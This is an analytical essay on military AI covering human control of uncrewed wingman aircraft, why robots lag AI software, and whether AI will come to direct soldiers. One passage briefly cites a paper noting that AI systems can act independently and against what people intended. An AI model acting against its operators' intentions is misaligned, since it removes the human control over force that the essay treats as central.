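Software can out-fly a pilot in some tests, but there are still reasons to leave the pilot in charge. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) draws the usual conclusion from the AlphaDogfight result, that AI can take over the tedious low-level manoeuvring and free pilots for strategy. Dogfighting is also a small part of the job. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), air combat now takes place mainly beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see.

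In that kind of fight, flying tight turns matters less than deciding which contacts are hostile, which to shoot at first and when to leave. A dogfight has a clear score, so developers can train a program until it wins, but whether shooting down one bomber is worth losing two CCAs and using half the remaining missiles depends on what the commander needs for the rest of the week.

This argument holds for now but may not last. Software in the Air Force's planning sprints already weighs fuel, risk and timing faster than people do, and the Congressional Research Service expects that future CCAs may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than human operators. Responsibility remains a stronger reason for pilots to direct CCAs. There is also a practical reason: when an enemy jams long-range links, the pilot in the nearby fighter may be the only authorised person whose commands can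 still reach the CCA.

A pilot can lead a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) without approving its every action. The CCA should dodge an incoming missile without waiting for approval, because the pilot would lose seconds reading the request and dodging harms nobody. But saving time is a poor reason to let it fire without approval. DARPA's trust experiments used a similar division, with pilots in jet trainers managing a larger battle while the software handled the dogfight.

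### Who fires the missile

The Air Force's own statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, adds in the same statement that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

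The broader those parameters are, the less the pilot decides. A pilot might authorise one missile at one identified aircraft within the next 30 seconds, or missiles at any hostile aircraft inside a defined block of airspace for the next ten minutes. In the second case, the software would choose the targets. Both could fit White's description, and the Air Force's statement does not make clear which it means. New Atlas writes that American protocol forbids autonomous release, but this overstates the Pentagon's rules, which require human judgement over the use of force but do not ban autonomous weapons outright.

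Beyond visual range, the pilot approves an attack on a target seen only as a symbol on a display. If the CCA is flying far ahead, the symbol may come from its sensors alone, which puts the pilot in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The pilot is better off if the fighter's own radar or a third aircraft independently detects the contact, but the second sighting in the F/A-18 shootdown was probably not independent. The AIM-120 also uses its own radar in the last part of its flight, so it could hit another aircraft close to the target instead.

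The operator who authorises a shot would normally be held responsible for it, but that is fair only if the operator had good information and enough time to judge it. If the software identified a friendly aircraft as hostile, its developer and the officer who accepted it for service would share the blame. Investigators could assign responsibility more easily if each CCA recorded its software version, what the pilot's display showed and how long the pilot had to look at it.

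### One pilot, two wingmen

The pilot of a single-seat F-22 already flies the aircraft, manages its sensors, assesses threats and decides when to shoot, as Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* points out, so flying a drone by hand as well is close to impossible. Even giving the drone orders can be hard. In the October 2025 flight the pilot used a tablet, and SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice-president admitted how hard it is to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The February 2026 test replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 itself.

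The fan-out formula used for ground robots assumes an operator with no other task. As an invented example, suppose a pilot needs 50 seconds of every minute for the fighter, leaving ten to direct CCAs. If each CCA needs one ten-second order every two minutes, two CCAs use all ten seconds. If a fight cuts the interval to 30 seconds, a single CCA needs 20 seconds a minute, twice what the pilot has. The example shows why the October 2026 flight with one CCA is weak evidence of how a pilot would manage the planned two. A useful trial would add a second CCA, then an enemy, and measure how well the pilot still flew the fighter.

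The F-22 poses a further difficulty because it has older communications equipment than the F-35 and must keep its radio emissions very low to stay hidden, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. An enemy might detect any order the pilot transmits, so the pilot has a reason to send few, broad orders. That pushes decisions toward the software for reasons unrelated to the quality of its judgement.

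The U.S. Marine Corps has paired F-35Bs with another uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, for attacks on air defences. Australia has instead tried giving control to an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar and command aircraft. In a December 2025 test, the operator authorised Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat to fire an AIM-120, which destroyed a target drone. This tested the weapon more fully than the American launches at digital targets. An operator at a console can give several drones far more attention than a fighter pilot can, but a Wedgetail is easy to see on radar and must stay well back, so the operator's signals travel farther and are easier to jam. The two-seat F-15E, which the U.S. Air Force is considering for later use with CCAs, would put a second crew member close to the fight.

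### When the link fails

Tom's Hardware lists electronic interference and lost communications among the things the Air Force still has to test. The Air Force has not explained publicly what a CCA will do when it loses contact with its operator. Its statement that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times" is more likely to hold on a test range than in a war with China, where jamming is nearly certain.

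A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that flies home when it loses its link is predictable, but an enemy could send them all home by jamming. One that continues its patrol stays useful as a sensor and decoy, but may fly into the path of aircraft whose pilots think it has left. It could also try to rejoin its fighter if it knows roughly where the fighter is, but its approach might reveal a stealthy aircraft's position. The best response depends on the mission, so the pilot or mission planner should choose one before take-off and know which one the software will follow.

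The choice matters more when weapons are involved. If only a person may order a launch, a CCA that loses its link cannot start an attack. This protects friendly aircraft, but it also lets the enemy prevent attacks by jamming the link. The case is harder if the link fails after a pilot approves a shot but before the CCA launches. The CCA might need another 20 seconds to reach a good firing position, and the target might turn out to be friendly in the meantime. Approval could expire after a few seconds without contact, which would waste some good shots but keep the CCA from acting on an outdated decision.

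### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** Commanders set the mission and the fighter pilot turns it into orders for the CCA. The software companies also have influence, because their programs decide what an order such as "patrol here" means in practice.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** The software chooses the manoeuvres. The operator chooses the target, or chooses limits within which the software may find one, and the Air Force has not said how wide those limits can be.

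3. **Who carries it out?** The CCA flies and launches the missile. The missile's own seeker then guides it for the last part of its flight.

4. **Who can stop it?** The operator can withhold a launch or send a new order, if the link works and the fighter leaves enough attention to notice the problem. Aboard the X-62A a safety pilot could switch off the AI directly. A CCA has nobody aboard to do that.

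5. **What happens when communication fails?** The jet has to keep flying, since it cannot halt like a ground robot. Under the Air Force's present rule it should not begin an attack alone. Whether it goes home, stays on patrol or looks for its fighter is a choice that the Air Force has yet to make public.

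## Why robots lag behind AI software

Tasks that people find easy are often harder to automate than tasks they find difficult. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar observations in the same decade.

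How long a task stays hard to automate depends on practical conditions that can change, such as data and hardware. Software now recognises faces well because engineers had millions of photographs to train it on, even though recognising a face is an ancient human skill. The usual explanation for why robots lag behind AI software is that evolution had millions of years to refine walking and seeing but very little time to refine mental arithmetic. People use the old skills without thinking, so they underestimate them. This explains why the lag surprises people better than it explains why the tasks are hard for machines.

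An infantry company has to both process information and do physical work. Software can summarise a day of radio intercepts in about a minute, but no army has a robot that can carry a wounded soldier down a stairwell full of rubble.

### Measures of progress

| Task | Latest result |
|---|---|
| New software tasks with checkable answers | Half completed, at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled work |
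| An AI company's research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% |
| Simulated tasks on many kinds of robot | 19% for the best AI model |
| Real robots sorting objects into bins | 58% in a familiar setting, 24% in an unfamiliar one |
| Real robots folding towels | 67% in a familiar setting, 43% in an unfamiliar one |
| Real robots folding laundry in unfamiliar homes | 99.1%, by the maker's count |
| Off-road driving | Complex terrain without human help; no speeds or distances published |
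| Humanoid robot in a U.S. Army trial | Walked and dug, failed to pour dirt into a bucket, collapsed |

The 27 hours is a "time horizon", a measure invented by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model with this horizon completes tasks that take skilled people 27 hours about half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times have about five years' experience but little or no knowledge of the project.

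Ordinary work is messier, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. That would put the task length at which they succeed half the time below three hours. Both this rate and the rate for longer tasks had at least doubled since March.

Robotics researchers usually report the share of set tasks that a robot completes. In *RobotWorld* (2026), five AI models each tried 84 simulated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the most, 16, and 63 tasks were not completed by any model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a survey of robots directed by general AI models, adds that Astra completed none of the 11 tasks that tested locomotion, such as walking.

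Unfamiliar surroundings lower the scores sharply. The bin and towel figures come from the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained to turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. Its unfamiliar settings differed in the individual robot, the workspace or the placement of the objects. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a steeper fall on a simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. Its model succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at the two tasks it had trained on and in 6 of 520 attempts at other tasks. Most failures came when the model's working memory filled up, a limit of the software rather than the robot.

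Companies that concentrate on one job do much better. The Grid Robotics survey attributes the laundry figure to Sunday Robotics. Mistakes in laundry are easy to fix, though, since a robot can pick up a shirt it drops.

Off-road driving is the most mature skill armies need from robots. DARPA's RACER programme, which ran the October test at Fort Knox, began in 2021. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in late 2025, using software that needs neither GPS nor a pre-mapped route. This is an advance on the Ukrainian supply robot, which followed a route that another robot had scanned.

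The vehicles' speed is less clear. Tom's Hardware reported that they drive cross-country at least as fast as a human driver could, but OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* gives that speed as the programme's minimum goal. DARPA's own summary, *RACER's Finish Line* (Shortridge, 2026), mentions only "mission-relevant speeds". At Fort Knox, the operator also marked out a passable corridor before the vehicles left. Kilometres driven per human intervention on unchecked ground would be a better measure.

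Nine finalists out of 103 entrants showed their technology at the humanoid trial in Quantico, Virginia, on 9–10 September 2026, according to LB.ua's *Армія США обрала пятьох переможців конкурсу з робототехніки xTechHumanoid* (2026). Several brought only a battery, a sensor or a program. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a video of Alex, a robot from IHMC Robotics, which crossed a field on voice commands and then walked through woods under remote control. Alex collapsed and was taken away on a gurney, but was still among the five winners. As an example of what the Army had asked for, Robert Griffin of IHMC described a robot that could run at 28 miles per hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours, and said that no existing robot could do this.

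### Why the two scales do not compare

Time horizons are measured in hours and robots' scores are percentages, so one can't be converted into the other. Researchers could time people on the robot tasks, but human time is a poor measure of how hard a physical task is for a robot. A program that takes a person 20 hours to write is usually harder than one that takes two hours, but a ditch that a soldier steps over in a second can stop a robot that has just driven 20 km.

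Robot tests also tend to be very short. Grid Robotics cites an estimate that the tasks in RoboDojo allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion. Many simulations pause while the AI model works out its next move. On the hardest routes of RT-Safe, a simulation of city driving, eight models succeeded safely in 19.8% of attempts when the simulation paused for them and in 0.7% when it kept running. On one real robot arm, AI agents spent about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

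The software scale is also biased, towards work that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Much of a military staff's work, such as deciding whether to try a feint, is just as hard to check. The 27-hour figure therefore overstates the gap between software and robots for work that depends on a planner's judgement.

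### Training data

AI companies train their models on text and code that people have published over decades. Codex, an OpenAI coding model from 2021, learned from 54 million public code repositories. Robot data mostly comes from running robots. According to Grid Robotics, 50 people on three continents spent a year recording DROID, a collection of robot movements. It holds about 350 hours, or seven hours per person. Video of people working is much easier to collect, but it does not record how hard a hand is gripping.

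A learning system also needs to know whether an attempt worked. Software can run a program's tests millions of times with nobody watching. For robots, engineers often use an AI model to judge video of the attempt, and these models tend to classify the attempt as a success when the video is ambiguous.

Armies could collect driving data quickly. If each of Ukraine's 31,398 ground robot missions in October lasted half an hour, and units saved the video with the driver's commands, they would have about 15,700 hours of data from that month, some 45 times as much as the DROID dataset. A model could learn a great deal about driving in eastern Ukraine from this data, but very little about handling objects.

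### Contact and friction

Training in simulation can replace some of the missing data. A four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes, with thousands of simulated copies training in parallel. This works because simulators model rigid bodies well. They are much worse at modeling mud, cloth, liquids and anything else that changes shape on contact.

A wrong friction value can make a vehicle brake too late. Its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice the product of the friction coefficient and gravitational acceleration. At 20 km/h, it needs about 2.6 metres to stop on dry gravel with a coefficient of 0.6, and about 7.9 metres on wet clay with a coefficient of 0.2. Software trained only on the gravel figure would brake about five metres too late on the clay.

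Cameras do not directly measure friction, weight or softness. Chip.pl's *Sześć kół, wojskowe rakiety i ani jednego kierowcy* (2026), a report on a six-wheeled military vehicle with self-driving software from Overland AI, notes that a camera shows the surface of a puddle but not the depth of the mud under it. The vehicle also handles differently with each load. Overland AI says the vehicle crossed rough ground with a heavy cargo, but did not disclose the cargo's weight, the route's length or whether a safety operator stood by. Aircraft avoid most of these problems because air behaves far more predictably than soil.

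### Reaction time

General AI models are far slower than human reflexes. A person's grip tightens about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, and reflexes that prevent a fall begin 60 to 140 milliseconds after a trip. Grid Robotics reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision when it controlled a robot directly, long enough for a vehicle at 20 km/h to travel about 100 metres. In another test, Astra planned a 30-second walk in 250 steps that each took about 40 seconds to compute, so the simulator was paused for nearly three hours in total.

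Engineers deal with this by splitting the work. A small controller on the robot corrects its balance 50 to 1,000 times a second, a trained program handles the grasping or steering, and the large model only decides what to do next. This solves much of the problem of slips and stumbles, but it does not help when a surprise needs both speed and thought, for example when a figure in a doorway might be a child. The fast layers can stop the robot, but stopping in the open may get it destroyed. Running the large model on board also uses battery power, while running it elsewhere requires a radio link that an enemy can jam.

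### Energy

The force needed to keep a vehicle rolling is its weight multiplied by a rolling-resistance coefficient, which is about 0.02 on a road and 0.2 in mud. A 300 kg robot weighs about 2,940 newtons, so it needs 59 newtons on the road. Driving a kilometre therefore takes 59 kilojoules, or 0.016 kWh, on the road and ten times as much in mud.

The table's other inputs are illustrative assumptions: that half the energy is lost in the motors, gears and tracks, that the computer, radio and sensors use 200 watts, and that the robot travels at 5 km/h on a 2 kWh battery.

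| | Road | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling resistance, per km | 0.016 kWh | 0.16 kWh |
| With losses | 0.033 kWh | 0.33 kWh |
| With electronics | 0.073 kWh | 0.37 kWh |
| Range | 27 km | 5.4 km |

On the road the robot's electronics use more energy than the wheels, so driving faster would extend the range. In mud nearly all the energy goes into moving. A commander who tested the robot on a road might send it to a position 10 km away, and after rain it would run out of energy about halfway there.

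A cart can carry a larger battery. At 0.15 kWh per kilogram, another 8 kWh would add about 53 kg, reducing the cargo by that weight but extending the range in mud beyond 20 km. Legged robots have much less capacity for extra batteries. Military Times reports that a humanoid needs a few kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts, the 24 hours of operation in Griffin's example would take 48 kWh, compared with roughly 4 kWh of food for a soldier. Batteries holding 0.2 kWh per kilogram would weigh 240 kg, about ten times the 50-pound load.

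Hydroplane, another of the Army's winners, proposes a hydrogen fuel cell. At 50% efficiency, generating 48 kWh of electricity takes about 3 kg of hydrogen, which might weigh 60 kg with its tank. That is a large improvement, but somebody would have to bring hydrogen to the front. LB.ua reports that the competition's organisers are now working on power supply.

### Wear and repair

Software does not wear out, and its maker can correct a fault in every copy overnight, but a robot's body changes as it works. Motors heat up and battery voltage drops under load, so the same command produces a weaker or later movement. Grid Robotics describes a simulated test in which researchers altered only the hardware and its setup, such as the camera mounting and the gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the success rate of eight robot models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

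Repairs also limit how many people robots can replace. Suppose a brigade runs 200 robots for eight hours a day, each robot has a fault every 50 operating hours, and each repair takes five hours of labour. The brigade then has 32 faults a day and needs 16 mechanics on ten-hour shifts. If better software lets each operator direct 20 robots instead of four, the brigade needs 10 operators instead of 50, but it still needs 16 mechanics. It would need more mechanics if the robots broke down far from a workshop or had no parts in common.

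### Will the gap close?

The best evidence that the gap between robots and AI software will close quickly is how fast general AI models have improved at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, with the same controls, a previous-generation model scored 0.88% and Astra scored 22.48%. Within two months, another team reached 85.0% with Astra by giving it a small set of tools and about a page of guidance for each task. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered table-top tasks, a specialised robot model scored 53% alone, while a system in which Astra directed that model and other tools scored 94%. Astra had no special training for these tasks. If robots can use the general knowledge in such models, the shortage of robot data will matter much less.

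Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports a prediction by a manufacturer's chief executive that humanoids could go to war as early as 2027. The American start-up Foundation Robotics sent two humanoids to Ukraine in February for testing, mainly in reconnaissance, according to Infostart's *Már az ukrán hadszíntéren vannak a humanoid robotok* (2026). The report gives no figures for how the robots performed, so the test shows interest in humanoids but not how capable they are.

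Those who expect the gap to last point to hardware, supply and maintenance. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues from Ukraine's experience that wheeled robots keep decisive advantages over humanoids in cost, endurance and survivability. Supply is a particular problem for Western armies. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Trung Quốc phát triển robot hình người trong quân sự*, which summarises a Reuters investigation.

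Chinese military researchers are also cautious. Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Sciences said that wide use would need breakthroughs in engineering, cost and production scale. A study from China's National University of Defence Technology described a scenario in which six combat robots, some of them humanoid, storm a building alongside soldiers, and predicted that such robots would arrive in five to ten years.

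The two forecasts are largely about different obstacles. Better models are likely to improve driving and simple handling within a few years, because data, contact and reaction time are at least partly software problems. The 85% on RoboDojo comes from a simulator, but such a fast rise is hard to dismiss. Batteries and spare parts improve more slowly than software. A new model can reach every headquarters in a day, while 10,000 robots at $30,000 each cost $300 million and need factories, trucks and mechanics. The quick forecast is therefore more convincing for wheeled robots on supply routes, and the slow one for robots with legs and hands that must work for days under fire.

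### Which jobs stay human

| Job | If robot learning closes the gap quickly | If hardware and maintenance keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans, sorting reports | Software, with people approving | Software, with people approving |
| Driving supplies | One dispatcher for many robots | Software on good routes, soldiers on the rest |
| Moving and treating the wounded | Robots lift and carry, a medic treats | Soldiers carry, a medic treats |
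| Entering and holding buildings | Robots go first, a few soldiers follow | Infantry |
| Repairing and recharging robots | Mechanics, with some help from robots | Mechanics, in growing numbers |

Planning looks the same under both forecasts because software already does much of it. Under the quick forecast, people mainly make decisions, handle exceptions and do repairs, and many of them are no longer in danger. Under the slow forecast, software takes over desk work first, and soldiers keep the jobs that need hands, legs and endurance, which are also the most dangerous. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke conclude from this kind of gap between software and robots that AI will come to direct soldiers.

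Planners can plan without knowing which forecast is right, because the two mistakes have different consequences. Keeping too many infantry while robots improve wastes money and exposes some soldiers to danger that a robot could have faced. If an army cuts its infantry early and its robots then get stuck in the mud, it has nobody to send in their place, and experienced sergeants take about ten years to replace.

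## The argument that AI will direct soldiers

An army that keeps its infantry while its software improves will have to decide what the software may tell soldiers to do. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, expects people to direct machines, but the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect AI to direct people in many of the important teams.

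### Scharre's centaur

Scharre set out his position in a 2016 law journal article and in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He took the image of the centaur, which has a man's head and torso on a horse's body, from chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in the 1990s, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people played with computers' help. For a time these teams beat both people and programs playing alone.

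Scharre argued that the same combination would be effective in war. Computers handle large amounts of data, react quickly and strike precisely, while people cope better with surprises and can make moral judgements. His example is an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can find and engage targets without help, but U.S. doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre wanted armed forces to copy this arrangement wherever they could, though he accepted that faster combat might move more people from being in the loop to being on the loop.

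A human-machine team outperforms its software alone only as long as the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and its human partner corrects four of the ten mistakes but overrules two good decisions. The team gets 92 right. If a better program gets 98 right, the partner might correct one of the two mistakes and still overrule two good decisions, and the team would get 97. Human-machine teams lost their advantage in chess this way, as Scharre now acknowledges.

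### The minotaur reply

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, turn the image upside down. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and their teams have AI for a head and soldiers for a body. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI handles the thinking in combat better than robots handle the physical work.
2. People defer to advice that has generally proved reliable.
3. Combat is getting faster, and it punishes forces that stop to question good advice.

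Sparrow and Henschke conclude that AI will effectively direct people in many teams, regardless of who is officially in charge. They count a team as a minotaur if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine, and they suspect that Scharre's own example, the anti-rocket gun, is one. An army could settle the dispute over the gun by showing its operators some false targets and counting how many they reject.

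### Software ahead of robots

The cases from Ukraine and Las Vegas support the premise that machines will take over thinking work sooner than physical work. Software drafts a plan for an air strike in under a minute, while infantry still have to enter and hold the dugouts that robots attack. Sparrow and Henschke expect that people will also be needed for a long time to place and load guns, build fortifications, and service a ship's engines. They say many planners missed this because the best-known military robots fly.

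The premise is less secure on the quality of AI's thinking. Military Strategy Magazine reported that experiments at the U.S. Army War College found language models unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering things for long. Access to ordinary software solves much of this. Uneven performance is a more lasting problem. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that in METR's tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Soldiers under such a commander would usually get excellent orders but occasionally an inexplicable one, with little warning of which was which.

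Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further, arguing on the podcast Angry Planet that AI will never be able to make command decisions, including choosing what to strike. "Never" is hard to defend given how quickly AI has improved. Sparrow and Henschke's argument also doesn't depend on AI commanding well. According to Israeli officers, Lavender largely determined who was on the list for attack, without anyone first having to show that it had a commander's judgement.

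### Why people defer

Sparrow and Henschke give two reasons for soldiers' deference to software. The first is automation bias, a mistake that training can reduce. The second is that software drawing on many sensors may have better information than the soldier, in which case overruling it would be wrong. Training would strengthen this second kind of deference, because a well-trained soldier knows when the software is more likely to be right.

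In the earlier cases, people deferred to a machine's reputation more than to its record. Patriot crews trusted a computer with known faults because the Army had taught them to. The soldiers at Fort Carson drove their unreliable robots by hand. Soldiers also don't trust AI automatically. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that members of the U.S. military doubted the merits of human-machine teams in a hypothetical war with a comparably strong enemy.

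Soldiers who doubt AI may still be directed by it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, a 2024 podcast discussion with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko describes surveys he ran with Sparrow. He reports that senior officers had learned to support AI systems they did not trust, and that cadets could be trained to trust AI that directs soldiers. An officer who supports a tool without trusting it can still order a platoon to use it, so soldiers can defer to AI because the institution requires it, even if they have no psychological tendency to do so.

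### A squad and its route

The U.S. Army has been developing headsets that would give infantry AI advice. The defence company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft in 2025. A 2022 request to industry, which Sparrow and Henschke cite, listed software to detect targets, help plan missions and act as a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke predict that the advice of such assistants will acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

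Nine soldiers have to reach a farm 800 metres away. The sergeant's headset recommends a ditch on the left because a drone detected movement on the road. The sergeant notices freshly turned earth at the mouth of the ditch, which may be a sign of mines, and would rather follow a hedge. The walk takes 16 minutes at 3 km/h, so checking the ditch with binoculars for half a minute would add about 3%. At this stage the recommendation is clearly advice.

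A software recommendation has more psychological force when the sergeant can't check it. If the headset shows only "left route, low risk", the sergeant doesn't know whether the software has already accounted for the state of the ground. The software may have drawn on a dozen sensors, and it has usually been right.

How much weight a sergeant should give the assistant's advice depends on how often the assistant has been right when the two disagreed. Suppose the company has logged 100 disagreements. In 70 of them the sergeant had only a hunch, and the assistant was right 64 times. In the other 30 the sergeant had seen something the sensors had missed, and the assistant was right 12 times.

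| Rule for the sergeant | Wrong choices in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 24 |
| Always follow your own judgement | 76 |
| Follow the assistant unless you have seen something it has missed | 18 |

Sparrow and Henschke are right that a sergeant who overrules the assistant on a hunch endangers eight other people for no good reason. But always obeying the assistant is worse than obeying it with an exception, even though it is right three times out of four.

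Institutional force comes from the company commander, who might start asking for a written explanation whenever a squad leaves the recommended route. A sergeant who follows the recommended ditch and loses two soldiers to a mine has followed procedure, while one who takes the hedge instead and loses two faces an inquiry. The advice becomes an order, because refusing it exposes the sergeant to more blame than obeying it, even when there is a good reason to refuse. Refusing becomes harder still once the neighbouring squad and the mortar crew see the recommended route on their own screens, because they may take anyone moving along the hedge for the enemy.

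The commander can undo most of this without switching off the assistant. The sergeant needs a quick way to change the route and send the change to every nearby unit. Inquiries should examine cases where a squad followed bad advice as closely as cases where it refused good advice.

### Where speed matters

Thomas Adams argued in the Army War College's journal in 2001 that faster combat would leave armies little choice but to hand many decisions to computers. Recent versions of the argument are blunter. *Humanity’s Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. According to Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*, David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan argue in Foreign Affairs that a side that insists on human approval before every move will lose. They also want decisions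 about life and death to remain essentially human.

The argument that people are too slow to check a machine's decisions holds for ballistic missile defense, as Patriot crews have known since 1991. It is weaker in other cases. In Gaza, officers approved targets in 20 seconds because the list was long, and a suspect asleep at home posed no immediate threat that required such speed. Air Force battle managers worked five to seven times faster with planning software than before, even though they still read its plans.

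Much of the pace of infantry operations depends on soldiers' physical limits. If an AI squad leader picks a route in one second and a sergeant needs 30, the AI saves about half a minute on a 16-minute walk. *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* points out that battles have lulls because people need rest, while AI does not. An AI that commands machines could exploit this by attacking without pause, but one that commands soldiers would exhaust them if it did the same.

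The argument for minotaurs is therefore strongest where machines can't do the physical work and soldiers have no time to question the software. Few kinds of combat clearly meet both conditions.

| Setting | Can machines do the physical work? | Is there time to question advice? | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Firing, yes; reloading and repair, no | Seldom | Software fires, crews serve it |
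| Air combat | Mostly | Seldom | Uncrewed aircraft replace some pilots |
| Artillery under return fire | Partly | Seldom | People load, software aims |
| A ship under missile attack | No | Seldom | Software directs the defence, the crew keeps the ship working |
| Infantry crossing open ground | No | Sometimes | Software gives warnings, a sergeant leads |
| Searching and holding a building | No | Usually | People lead |

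Artillery is the best of Sparrow and Henschke's examples. Soldiers who carry shells to a gun are a minotaur team in the full sense when software chooses the target and aims the gun. Sparrow expects infantry combat to be among the last kinds of fighting that robots take over, and combat in space and under water to be among the first.

### If robots catch up

Better robots would undermine the argument, because an army that can send a robot up a staircase doesn't need to send a soldier. AI would then replace soldiers rather than direct them. Software-directed infantry could be a brief phase if robot learning closes the gap in physical ability within a few years, or last for decades if batteries, legs and spare parts hold robots back.

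Sparrow and Henschke propose better robots as an alternative for countries that dislike minotaurs. But they warn that the same research could strengthen the case for AI command, because software that lets a robot cope with mud, rubble and uncertainty might also be better at planning a battle.

The conclusion that AI will direct soldiers would still hold with better robots, but more narrowly, because AI would direct repair crews more than riflemen. Sparrow and Henschke regard an autonomous weapon as the head of a minotaur whose body is the crew that loads, refuels and repairs it. Sparrow imagines a submarine whose computer makes every combat decision while one or two mechanics grease the engines and reload the torpedoes. The 16 mechanics who keep a brigade's 200 robots running would be in a similar position if software decided which robot they fixed first.

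### Where the team ends

Sparrow and Henschke concede that the difference between minotaur and centaur teams depends on where one draws the team's boundary. If an AI assistant leads a squad, one hopes that a human officer commands the AI, which makes the squad a minotaur inside a centaur. Even an AI general would presumably take its war aims from a civilian government. Sparrow compares this to Uber, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go and people run the company.

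The concession makes both predictions hard to refute. Nearly every army will have a person at the top, which fits Scharre's prediction, and somebody who does what a screen tells them, which fits Sparrow and Henschke's. It is more useful to check whether the person at each level can change what happens below. Suppose a captain supervises an AI that directs nine squads and gives each a new instruction every three minutes. At three instructions a minute, a captain who did nothing else would have 20 seconds for each, the same as the officer who approved Lavender's targets.

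*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) describes the same thing in civilian organisations. In a hospital, for example, AI may set the default order in which patients are seen, while doctors keep a limited override. Managers may believe that people are firmly in control because the override exists and people are still responsible.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives a different reason why the centaur is misleading. It argues that the image suggests the machine is an extension of its user, when AI systems can act independently and against what people intended. The paper instead describes people as handlers, who have to manage such a system with judgement and care. This resembles General Coffman's comparison of robots to working dogs, and it fits a robot better than an assistant that tells its user where to go.

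### Scharre's answer

Scharre replied to Sparrow directly on the US Army War College podcast *AI* (2023). He conceded that physical work had proved harder to automate than he and others expected, and that human partners no longer add anything in chess, where "the human just gets in the way". Kasparov has since described a "shepherd" who picks the right program for a job and leaves the playing to it.

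Scharre argued that people can choose how AI is used. China and the United States use the same facial recognition technology very differently because their governments and societies made different choices. He said some military decisions may belong to people even if machines would make them better, and he called the use of force the essence of the military profession. He also expected adoption to be slow, because AI then accounted for about 1% of the U.S. defence budget and officers tend to resist tools that threaten their identity, as sailors resisted steam engines.

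The point about slowness now looks weak. Nichols reports that the Pentagon's general AI service reached 1.5 million users in six months, and three American commands now work with Agent Network. The point about choice has held up better, but Sparrow's reply is that a country whose enemy wins battles by putting AI in command will find it hard to keep refusing. Sparrow also asked defence experts who praised autonomous weapons whether they would build the next submarines with no room for people, and few said they would. Armies evidently do hold back when the stakes are high, though a war might quickly change that.

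### Warehouses and points

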